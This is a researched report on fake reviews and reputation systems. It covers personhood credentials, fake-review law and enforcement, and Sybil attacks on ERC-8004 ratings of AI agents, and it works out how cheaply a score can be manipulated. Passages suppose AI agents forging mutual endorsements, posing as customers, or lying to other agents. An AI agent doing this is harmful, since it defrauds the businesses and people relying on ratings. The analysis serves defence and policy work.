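Personhood credentials can limit how many accounts a person opens, but one person can run thousands of AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, describes how someone could exploit this to fake a trusted trading partner. An agent registers many identities, which vouch for one another and build up clean histories. Another agent checks the shared ratings to decide whether to do business and finds what looks like a popular supplier with many independent endorsements. It goes ahead, and the fake endorsements outweigh any warning from a genuine customer.

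Their remedy is to tie every agent to a verified "principal", the person or organisation it acts for. The rating system can then detect that the endorsements all come from one source and disregard them. But a large company's agents may have had hundreds of real dealings with a supplier, so a less drastic rule would cap each principal's total weight instead.

Agents can far outnumber their human principals. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 agents each. People may have good reasons for running many agents, so this ratio doesn't measure fraud, but it does show that the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of independent opinions.

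Counting principals requires less information than holding them responsible. A rating system can stop one person from endorsing themselves through fifty agents if all fifty are tied to the same pseudonym. But a customer who loses money needs to know whom to sue, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential alone doesn't provide a name. Companies also need some other form of identification, since a company isn't a person and one owner can register several companies.

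Nobody can currently impose such a scheme across the open internet. Reid and colleagues note that commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. A business could still refuse to deal with unidentified agents. According to Axios, the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to confirm that a person approved certain actions by an AI system.

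### Four people who might post a review

The table compares how the schemes would handle a bot farm, a paid reviewer, an honest customer who writes with AI, and someone who steals or buys credentials. A good scheme should let the honest customer's review through.

| Who posts | Personhood credential | Signed photograph | Agent bound to a principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot farm | Limits it to the credentials it can obtain | Forces it to stage or forge pictures | Exposes agents with a shared owner |
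| Paid human reviewer | Accepts the review, but limits repeat accounts | Accepts a real picture of the product | Doesn't reveal the payment |
| Real customer drafting with AI | Accepts the review | Supports the picture, not the text | Identifies the customer's agent, if one posts |
| Thief or buyer of credentials | Accepts the review until the credential expires or someone revokes it | May accept forgeries made with a stolen signing key | Blames the wrong person |

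Personhood credentials are most useful against bot farms. They would have little effect on the Facebook refund trade, because its recruits are real people, but they might raise its price. A recruit who risks a lasting ban from Amazon's reviews may want more than a $6 commission, if Amazon catches enough recruits to make the threat credible.

None of the schemes can enforce Yelp's rule that reviewers must write in their own words, because a verified person can paste in text from ChatGPT or hand the account to an AI agent. This limitation is an advantage for sites that allow honest customers to use AI.

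Stolen and purchased credentials are the most serious weakness. In 2023 fraudsters were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*. It was unclear whether the scans were genuine or had worked. Worldcoin denied having a problem with black-market scans but acknowledged several hundred cases of fraud. In April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT posted a screenshot of verified World accounts on sale for as little as 50 cents, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*. The screenshot doesn't show that buyers could use the accounts, and a selfie check might stop them.

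Stricter checks do seem to raise prices. SecurityBrief Asia reports research in which a bundle of someone's identity details cost about $30, while cryptocurrency accounts that had already passed document and biometric checks cost $200 to $400. If a credential costs *p* and lasts for *n* fake reviews before the site bans it, each review costs

*p* / *n*.

If a forger posts ten reviews with each credential, each review costs 5 cents at the lowest World price, $3 if the credential costs $30, and $30 if it costs $300. A seller who earns $12.50 on each household item would recover the $3 with one extra sale, but would need three to recover the $30. The deterrent therefore depends on the credential's price and how quickly the site notices misuse. A monthly limit on reviews would also help, because the forger would have to wait or buy more credentials.

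### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

Critics object that people may have to give up sensitive data to prove they are real people. Regulators have repeatedly acted against World on these grounds. Torpey reports that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in 2024, after finding its collection of face and iris images excessive. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete biometric data because it had used cryptocurrency to induce consent, and the Philippine regulator ordered it to stop for similar reasons. Payment may also weaken the credentials, since someone who enrols only for the money has little reason not to sell the account.

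World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, replies that people don't have to give the company their photos, and points to its open-source code. Adler and colleagues add that a credential needn't use biometrics, and that sites may otherwise demand passports or driving licences, which reveal far more. This is a good reason to prefer personhood credentials to identity checks, but it doesn't show that a review site needs either.

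The cryptography also provides only limited privacy. It prevents sites from matching people by their credentials, but sites can still track people through their browsers. A person's pseudonym on a site may link everything they write there, so a reviewer who gives away their identity in a complaint about a landlord could also be identified as the author of an earlier review of a clinic.

The concern that credentials would exclude people is harder to answer. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but its proof of human still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Adler and colleagues recommend offering several ways to enrol and keeping credentials optional for basic services. They also argue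 that credentials could help people who have no digital identity.

Optional credentials can still become compulsory in practice. Adler and colleagues expect people to distrust agents without credentials, because a trustworthy owner would have little reason not to get one. The same reasoning would apply to human reviewers. A migrant worker without papers who posted a true review of an employer would then look like a bot. A site could reduce the harm by publishing reviews from people without credentials and excluding them from the average score, but any summary based on that score would then omit the worker's complaint.

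Issuers would also gain power over who can be heard. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues propose audits, public oversight and a choice of issuers. A choice of issuers makes it harder for any one to silence someone, but every issuer a site accepts could flood it with invented people. A site could limit the damage by capping how much each issuer's credentials can affect a score, but honest people who rely on a small issuer might then count for less.

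## Do laws against fake reviews deter them?

Checks on purchases and identity make fake reviews more expensive to post, and laws add the risk of a fine afterwards. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all ban fake reviews, but they place very different duties on the sites that publish reviews.

### What the rules forbid

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has a rule on reviews that took effect on 21 October 2024. The rule, attached to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), bans businesses from writing or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or their experience with it. Businesses also may not buy such reviews if they knew or should have known they were false, pay for reviews on condition that they are positive, pretend that a review site they control is independent,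 or hide bad reviews while implying that they show them all. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

The rule has large gaps, which FTC staff describe in answers to businesses' questions. It doesn't apply to ordinary customers, even those who accept money for a five-star review. Sites that just host reviews are exempt and have no duty to investigate them. The rule covers false claims about a reviewer's experience but not about their opinion, so it doesn't cover a customer who says they like a kettle they hate. It also doesn't specifically prohibit companies from asking only satisfied customers for reviews, although that could break the broader law that the FTC enforces.

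The rule doesn't mention AI-written text, but it bans reviews by invented customers whether a person or a language model wrote them. JD Supra's *The FTC's New Teeth* quotes the FTC as saying the rule would help "deter AI-generated fake reviews".

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has applied to reviews since April 2025. It bans fake reviews, reviews that hide an incentive, and services that help traders obtain either. Sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps against fakes, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says should include ways to detect, investigate and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide that a company has broken the law and fine it without going to court first.

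EU rules that took effect in May 2022, under Directive 2019/2161, ban false reviews and endorsements. A trader that shows reviews must say whether and how it checks that they come from real customers, and can't claim they do without taking reasonable steps to check.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that publish reviews | Exempt if they only host them | Must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes | Must disclose any checks, and can't claim reviews are genuine without checking |
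| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | 10% of global turnover | Varies by country, but at least 4% of turnover in the affected countries for some cross-border cases |
| Names AI-written text | No | No | No |

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

American enforcement began slowly. By late December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). That case, against Growth Cave, mainly concerned false claims about how much customers could earn. On 22 December the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name.

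More cases followed in 2026. In April the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees. It also alleged that bots with fake profiles had posted software-generated comments on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but TruHeight and its two owners had to pay only $750,000 because they couldn't afford the rest. In May the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general sued Premium Home Service and asked for civil penalties under the rule, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*. In October a court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics, which offers help to victims of sextortion. *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026) lists deceptive review practices among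 the allegations.

The largest sum came from the fashion retailer Shein, which agreed on 24 November to pay $100 million to compensate customers. But the FTC's allegations also covered shipping times and the origin of Shein's cotton, so it is unknown how much of the payment was for reviews. Shein did not admit liability, according to *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The FTC had earlier settled with another clothing retailer, Fashion Nova, for $4.2 million over blocked negative reviews.

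Britain's CMA sent 54 advisory letters about fake reviews in July 2025. TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* notes that the CMA also obtained undertakings that year, under the older law, from Amazon and Google to improve how they identify and remove fakes.

The CMA opened its first review cases under the new Act on 27 March 2026. The five companies are Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists (Cassels, Peters and Machado, *Compliance Landscape Shifts As CMA Targets Fake Reviews*, 2026). The CMA is investigating whether Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria (BCLP, *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews*). It is also looking at whether Just Eat's system inflated some restaurants' scores and whether Pasta Evangelists offered undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews (Lewis Silkin, *The UK consumer law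 revolution*, 2026).

In mid-October, Cochrane (2026), the CMA's head of consumer protection, reported in *Direct consumer enforcement* that fines since April had exceeded £11.8 million across all kinds of consumer cases. She did not link any of that money to fake reviews. In the EU, Italy's €4 million fine on Trustpilot, which the company disputes, is a rare penalty against a review site.

Most of these cases involve methods that don't need AI, such as reviews written by staff and discounts for praise. A case in Singapore involves the sale of fake reviews, which AI has made easier. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that the country's consumer regulator accused one provider of supplying about 100 businesses with AI-generated reviews and paid reviewers. If the allegation is right, a single case against a provider could cut off the supply to about 100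 businesses.

### The order against Rytr

Regulators could also act against companies whose software writes the reviews. The FTC tried this in September 2024 with Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that had a feature for reviews and testimonials. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, a user could enter a little generic information and generate as many reviews as they liked.

The FTC argued that Rytr's review generator gave users the means to deceive people, and that offering it was itself an unfair practice. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The tool could also produce claims unrelated to anything the user had entered, according to Mondaq's *The FTC walks back its Rytr enforcement action*. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that the FTC concluded the feature's "likely only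 use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 a final order banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. Two commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, dissented.

A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC cancelled the order. President Trump had told it, in his AI Action Plan, to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and the other remaining commissioner, Mark Meador, argued that the original complaint hadn't described a violation. A company can be liable for supplying the means of deception if it provides deceptive marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. They found that the complaint supported none of these grounds. In it, the FTC hadn't alleged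 that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, and had acknowledged that a customer could use the tool to draft an honest one.

They rejected the unfairness argument for similar reasons. A practice is legally unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The complaint contained no evidence of such harm. Ferguson had earlier warned that the FTC's reasoning would also apply to the makers of pencils and printers.

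The lack of evidence that any fakes were published was a weakness in the case. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil doesn't invent details about a product. Someone who generates a thousand reviews is also unlikely to be a customer who needs help describing a purchase. Evidence about what the heaviest users did with their reviews might have supported a narrower case, and the 2025 decision leaves that possibility open. British law may be stricter, since it bans services that help traders obtain fake reviews, but it presumably wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot.

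Banning Rytr's review-writing feature would probably have done little to reduce fake reviews, because any chatbot can write one. Brokers who supply accounts and purchases look like better targets than companies that supply only the text.

### When does a fine deter?

A seller who cares only about money will post a fake review if the profit from it, *g*, exceeds the penalty they expect to pay:

*g* > *p* × *c* × *F*,

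where *p* is the chance that a regulator catches them, *F* is the fine, and *c* is the share of it that the regulator manages to collect.

A fake review of the $30 household item from the section on proof of purchase costs about $23.50, and each extra sale earns the seller $12.50. If the review brings in five extra sales, the seller gains $39. If each fake review counts as one violation and the regulator collects the full American penalty of $53,088, a 1 in 1,360 chance of being caught would be enough to cancel that gain.

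Actual penalties can be far smaller. If TruHeight had 3,000 fake reviews, its $750,000 payment came to at most $250 for each, since some of the money may have been for its health claims. At $250 a review, the chance of being caught would have to be about one in six to deter sellers, and for most it is almost certainly much lower. Sherry He and colleagues found about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting fake reviewers on Facebook in 2019 and 2020, whereas the FTC has brought only a handful of cases in the two years since its rule took effect. Platforms catch many more fakes than regulators do, but often only after the seller has profited.

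Both *p* and *c* are lower for anonymous foreign sellers. A regulator may not know who they are, and if it finds out, they may have no assets it can seize. They can also abandon an account and open another. But being foreign doesn't protect a company with a valuable business to lose. Shein, which started in China and is now based in Singapore, still agreed to pay $100 million.

The American INFORM Consumers Act requires marketplaces to disclose the names and addresses of high-volume sellers so that they are easier to identify. Temu agreed to a $2 million penalty in September 2025 over alleged failures to do so, according to Reed Smith's *FTC enforcement action against Temu underscores importance of INFORM Consumers Act*. Disclosure may make sellers who fake reviews more likely to be caught, but it doesn't help a regulator collect from a seller whose money is all abroad.

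Governments can instead put more responsibility on platforms, which are easier to find and fine. Osborne recommends this in her October 2026 report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Many of the sellers and brokers she describes are outside Canada, so Canadian regulators can't easily tackle them. She wants new federal legislation requiring review sites to detect and report fakes and to penalize sellers more harshly, such as by suspending them or lowering their products in search results. Social media companies would have to block more of the searches that lead to fake-review groups and check their advertisers more carefully. Osborne expects little from public awareness campaigns, which fits the evidence that readers can't tell real reviews from fake ones.

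Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon's marketing practices around reviews, including whether the company has a "business interest" in leaving fakes up, but has made no finding against it. Stricter duties on sites to remove fakes could backfire. If a site risks a fine for every fake it misses but nothing for deleting an honest review, it has a reason to delete anything doubtful, including true complaints.

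*Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (Scripps News, 2026) reports on a George Mason University study suggesting that businesses that use fake positive reviews can damage their reputation and lose customers' trust. That fits Sherry He and colleagues' finding that one-star reviews rose after Amazon sellers stopped buying fake positive reviews, though those sellers' sales had risen first. The risk of a bad reputation should deter a restaurant that hopes to be open in ten years much more than a seller who plans to drop the product in two months.

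It is hard to tell how much the laws have reduced fake reviews. Osborne describes an open trade in them, so the laws haven't ended the problem, but there might be even more fakes without them. The laws have probably had more effect on large, identifiable companies than on brokers and small sellers who can disappear.

### Fake ratings of AI agents, and by them

The American rule would cover many fake ratings of AI agents. An agent that a company sells is a product or service like any other, so the rule would apply if the company bought false five-star reviews of it from supposed customers. The rule covers ratings without text if they appear on a site or platform that collects and displays customers' evaluations. A company that had its own agent pose as a satisfied customer would also be falsely claiming that the reviewer exists. The company would be liable, since the rule binds businesses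 and an AI agent isn't one.

The rule is harder to apply to ratings that agents openly give one another, because it defines a consumer review as an evaluation by a consumer or purported consumer, and an agent that identifies itself as software is neither. FTC staff similarly say that AI-generated avatars in advertisements don't give "consumer reviews" as the rule defines them. If an agent buys something for a person and then rates the shop on that person's behalf, the rating might count as the person's own, but the rule doesn't settle this.

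It is also unclear how far the rule covers fake popularity. It bans buying or selling fake "indicators of social media influence", such as followers and likes, including those generated by bots. Bought GitHub stars might qualify, since stars resemble likes and GitHub users can follow one another. Inflated download counts on a marketplace like ClawHub fit the definition less well, but using them to mislead customers could still break general laws against deception.

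When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applies to such agents as to any other product. A company's claims to customers about its agent must therefore be clear and not misleading, which would rule out advertising it with invented ratings. Consumer law offers much less protection when one company's agent lies about another's and no consumer is involved. The cheated company might be able to sue for fraud or breach of contract, but it would first have to find out who runs the agent that lied.

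## Do public ratings of AI agents work today?

An agent cheated by another agent may never find out whom to sue, so it needs some reason to trust the other agent before it pays. An agent looking for a translation service, for example, may have only the service's own description to go on. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the common protocols for agents' messages and payments leave each developer to decide whom to trust.

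The sums are also tiny. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on one network in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about five cents each. Nobody would go to court over five cents, and people are unlikely to check each payment by hand. It is easier to rely on a record of how the other agent treated earlier customers. A single company could keep that record, as Amazon does for its sellers, but many developers want agents to deal with one another without a company in the middle.

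### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for keeping such records on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. A blockchain is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so no single operator can quietly delete a bad review. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis set out the first draft in *ERC-8004* (August 2025), and the system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

It has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The reputation registry holds ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning a job and comparing the results. Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on the three blockchains they studied as of May 2026, so ratings were the main evidence available.

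A rating contains the agent's number, the reviewer's wallet address, a numerical value and up to two short tags, such as "quality" or "uptime". The reviewer can add a link to a longer report, which may include proof of payment. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that the software takes the address from the wallet that sends the rating, so nobody can post under another wallet's address without stealing that wallet's key. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible on the ledger.

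The software prevents only an agent's owner, and any operator the owner has approved, from rating the agent. Anyone else with a wallet can rate it, even if they have never used it. Opening a wallet is free, so an owner can evade the rule by opening a second one and moving a few cents into it.

Earlier drafts required agents to authorise each client before the client could rate them, and a later draft from 2025 also limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version now in use has neither restriction. Under the authorisation rule, owners could still have praised their own agents by authorising their own wallets. The rule would have kept strangers from attacking an agent with false complaints, but it would also have let a dishonest agent block ratings from the customers it meant to cheat.

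Ratings also attach to an agent's ID number rather than to its owner. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes an identity on the blockchain from a lasting economic identity, and notes that ERC-8004 provides only the first. An owner can therefore escape a bad record by registering again, or sell a good one by transferring the identity along with its ratings.

### What the registries held in May 2026

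Earlier studies looked only at Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, covering more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
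| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Most of the registered agents seem to be placeholders. The same stock description of a trading agent appears on 49,187 of them, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. Even the shares in the second row may be too high, because they count services that the files declare, and some of those services may not work. Reserving a name for later is not dishonest, but the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents offer a working service.

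On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents (41%) had no link to a registration file, so nobody could have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that as of 9 June, about 95% of some 34,000 agents on Ethereum had never had a reviewer, and that agents there rarely rated one another. OB-David thinks Ethereum's high fees may explain part of this, and some dealings may leave no trace on the ledger.

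The registries have kept growing. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains by 3 August, with nearly four-fifths of the ratings on Base. Some of these figures seem inconsistent with the earlier ones, as they include only 11,705 ratings on BNB Smart Chain, compared with 29,444 in May, although nobody can remove a rating from the ledger. Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public service that summarises the registries, while Xiong and colleagues read the ledgers themselves, which is probably more reliable.

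### Scores that don't share a scale

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for trusting an agent's average score. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few false ratings must not be able to change the score much. Each rating must reflect a real interaction with the agent, and faking the score must cost more than the faker could gain. They concluded that the reputation registry met none of these conditions.

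Reviewers can enter almost any number and invent their own tags, so ratings often use different scales. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of these reported revenue. On Ethereum, some reviewers used the tag "reachable" for yes (1) or no (0), and others used it for a score out of 100. An agent with two ratings, 95 for quality and 1 for being reachable, would average 48 even though both reviewers were satisfied.

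Looking at one tag at a time helps, but not always. Scores tagged "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4 and an upper quartile of 86, presumably because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Agents' scores also differed between blockchains. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, nearly all scored 90 to 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores had almost no correlation (0.05). If both measured how good the agents were, they should agree more closely.

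### One false rating among 1,552

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, which a single extreme value can ruin. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker adds one rating of *v*. The new average is

(*nm* + *v*) / (*n* + 1).

To bring the average to a target *t*, the attacker sets this equal to *t* and solves for *v*:

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. To reduce its average to zero, the attacker needs

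*v* = 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9 ≈ −155,000.

The software would accept this, because its only limit is 10<sup>38</sup> in either direction. The same formula can be used to raise an average. An agent with four ratings of 80 can reach an average of 90 with one more rating of 5 × 90 − 4 × 80 = 130. Having more honest ratings hardly protects an agent, since the attacker can enter a larger number for about the same fee.

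Limiting every value to between 0 and 100 stops this trick. The attacker then has to submit many ratings at the limit. To raise an average from *m* to *t*, the number of ratings of 100 needed is

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*),

rounded up. Using the median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, gives more protection to an agent with many honest ratings, because the attacker needs about as many false ratings as there are honest ones. The table gives the number of false ratings and their cost at Base's median fee of $0.0027 each. It assumes that each agent's honest ratings are all close to their average.

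| How the score is worked out | Pull 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9 down to 90 or below | Raise four ratings of 80 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, any value allowed | 1 rating, $0.003 | 1 rating, $0.003 |
| Average, values limited to 0–100 | 171 ratings, $0.46 | 4 ratings, $0.01 |
| Median | 1,552 ratings, $4.19 | 4 ratings, $0.01 |

Using the median makes attacking the popular agent over a thousand times more expensive, but four dollars is still very little to ruin a business with that many good ratings. For the newcomer, the median is no better than the limited average. Most agents are more like the newcomer. Xiong and colleagues found that even with values limited to 100, the typical agent on each blockchain needed only one top rating to reach 90, and 68–88% of agents needed five or fewer.

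Counting each reviewer only once would also help, since one wallet on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. But an attacker could open a new wallet for each rating, and once false ratings outnumber honest ones, the attacker can set the median.

### Little evidence of real dealings, and almost no cost

On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings had no proof of payment or link to a task. These ratings could still be honest, because honest reviewers don't need to attach evidence. So Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each reviewer's wallet on Base had ever sent the kind of payment x402 normally uses. Only 6.2% had, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

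Some of the other reviewers may have paid from a different wallet or used a free service. A reviewer also doesn't need to buy anything to test whether an agent responds, so a rating for "uptime" may be honest. But another agent reading the record can't tell these ratings from invented ones.

A false rating costs only the transaction fee, which has a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. One rating is usually enough to move a score past 90, so the median cost of doing that is the same. By comparison, faking a verified purchase of the $30 household item in the earlier example cost about $23.50.

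Xiong and colleagues compare the fee on Base with what agents there earn. Among agents whose payments they could trace, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack. This ratio may overstate what an attacker stands to gain, since $0.70 is everything the agent had been seen to earn and an attacker wouldn't necessarily get any of it. It still shows that the fee is no deterrent. The study doesn't establish whether anyone has lost money because of a false rating.

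### Tracing reviewers by their first funds

A new wallet needs a little money to pay the fee for its first rating, and the ledger usually shows where that money came from. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybil attacks. If wallet A was the first to send money to wallet B, and B was the first to send money to C, they put B and C in the same group. They also joined groups across blockchains when the funder's address was the same. They then flagged reviewers who shared an original funder.

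| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings if those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The test could flag many honest people. Someone who buys cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraws it to a new wallet may receive it from the same account as thousands of strangers. Xiong and colleagues excluded money from smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but they don't mention excluding money from exchanges' accounts. They also give no false-positive rate.

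The test flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum as coordinated, but the true share depends heavily on how often it wrongly flags independent reviewers. We can estimate that share with the correction for a detector's mistakes used earlier for fake reviews. Suppose the test catches 95% of coordinated reviewers. If it wrongly flags 10% of independent ones, about 75% of all reviewers are coordinated. If it wrongly flags 70% of independent ones, because most of them withdrew money from the same few exchanges, only about 14% of all reviewers are coordinated.

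On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged reviewers don't behave like ordinary customers. About 45 wallets wrote roughly 28,000 ratings, or more than 600 each. One funder was behind 20 wallets that posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and nearly three-quarters of those ratings were exactly 70. The busiest day brought 6,295 ratings. On Ethereum, however, flagged reviewers wrote fewer than three ratings each on average, while the others wrote about eleven. Many of the flagged Ethereum reviewers could be ordinary people who use the same exchange, though a careful forger would also spread ratings across many wallets, so the Ethereum figure is the least reliable.

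The test can miss coordination too. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the wallets then did nothing more. The main test probably missed this group because it ignores money from smart contracts. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes the flagged reviewers as members of "candidate" campaigns, which is fairer than calling them all fakes.

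The reviewers' motives aren't all clear. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other ratings. The increase was nearly 16 points for agents with a valid file and a declared service, which are the ones someone might hire. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged ratings lowered scores by about 9 points, which would be unexpected if they were paid praise. Some of the activity there may be automated posting that isn't meant to promote any particular agent.

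A rating costs twenty times as much on Ethereum as on Base, and a much smaller share of Ethereum's ratings came from flagged reviewers. Even a five-cent fee may discourage people from posting in bulk. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only three blockchains, which also differ in many other ways.

### Whose ratings should count?

The designers of ERC-8004 warned in a draft on Ethereum's website that summaries of an agent's ratings are open to Sybil attacks unless the user filters by reviewer, and said they expected others to build systems for judging the reviewers. CryptoSlate reports that in the newer version, software must supply a list of reviewers to get a summary. So the designers had already acknowledged the weakness that Xiong and colleagues measured. The more damaging finding is that so few ratings remain on two of the blockchains once a filter removes the suspicious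 ones. An agent new to the market also has no obvious way to choose reviewers for its list.

Some services already filter ratings. QuickNode's site for browsing the registry ignores values outside 0–100 when it calculates a score, and gives less weight to ratings from wallets with little history. The first filter stops the crude attack with −155,000, but a patient attacker can prepare for the second by opening wallets months in advance. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed add-on that combines ratings from several blockchains, halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full weight only to agents with at least 1,024 ratings, which cost less than $3 in total at Base's median fee.

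A filter can also penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. In a discussion of another proposed standard, *ERC-8210*, the operators of a scoring service said they might ignore suspected fake reviews instead of marking down the agents that received them. This seems right, because otherwise anyone could spend a few cents on obvious fakes to lower a competitor's score. Filtering by reviewer can also reduce reviewers' privacy, since it works only if they are recognisable, and their ratings may then reveal whom they do business with. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes letting clients rate agents without linking the rating to their address.

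Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard itself include one agreed test of whether an agent is live, and a fixed unit and range for each tag. They also recommend that its built-in summary use a median, or an average that leaves out extreme values, and limit how much any one reviewer can contribute. These changes look fairly easy to make, and they would prevent accidental confusion as well as the cheapest attacks.

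The other recommendations are harder to carry out. Xiong and colleagues want each rating to refer to an interaction that others can verify, or at least want a count of the ratings that do. Asking for proof won't be enough. The registry's software doesn't check the proofs, and of the 770 ratings on Base that claimed a proof of payment, 92.6% came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues also want ratings to cost more as their influence grows, for example through a deposit that a reviewer forfeits after losing a dispute. Someone would have to judge the disputes, and a deposit, like the rating fees discussed earlier, could put off honest customers.

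Finally, Xiong and colleagues propose limiting the influence of each person instead of each wallet, by grouping wallets with a common funder, and extending the ban on self-rating to wallets that an agent's owner has funded. This would catch careless owners, but others could fund each new wallet through an exchange. A filter that treated everyone funded by that exchange as one person would also limit all its honest customers to one person's influence. Xiong and colleagues haven't tested any of these changes.

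The standard has changed little since. *SoK* (2026), a review from October, still lists it as a draft and notes that evidence of completed work remains optional. In mid-2026, developers in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, were still revising the validation registry and had drafted an extension to let several independent checkers vote on the same work. Registered identities had passed 550,000 by October, according to Zhang, Luo and Kate. They propose capping what an agent can pay a stranger at the amount of trust extended by agents it already knows, so that creating ten thousand fake identities wouldn't raise the cap. *Anduin* (2026) instead proposes deriving reputation from the payments themselves.

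## Can payment records make agent ratings costly to fake?

A rating in ERC-8004's open registry costs at most a few cents to fake, and the reviewer needn't have dealt with the agent. Payments look like better evidence, because a buyer who keeps paying for a service presumably finds it useful. *Anduin*, which Circle Research published in November 2026, therefore uses payment records instead of stated opinions. It starts with the providers a buyer already pays, finds other buyers who pay them, and ranks the new providers that those buyers also use.

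Circle issues USDC, the digital dollar that most of these payments use, so it gains if people trust agents to spend it.

### How an x402 payment works

The payments use x402, named after the web status code "402 Payment Required". Suppose an agent asks a server for a weather forecast. The server replies with the code, a price and an address to pay. According to Coinbase's *How x402 works*, the agent then signs a payment and repeats its request with the payment attached. A facilitator, a company that handles payments for the seller, checks the payment. The server prepares the forecast, the facilitator transfers the money, and the server sends the forecast to the agent.

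The agent doesn't need a checkout page or an account with the seller. Circle, which runs two facilitators, says credit cards work poorly for such purchases because they have high fixed fees and settle slowly.

When a facilitator settles each payment on a blockchain, anyone can see which wallet paid which, when and how much. But the agent commits to paying for a forecast before seeing it, so a single payment is evidence that the agent wanted a forecast, not that the forecast was good.

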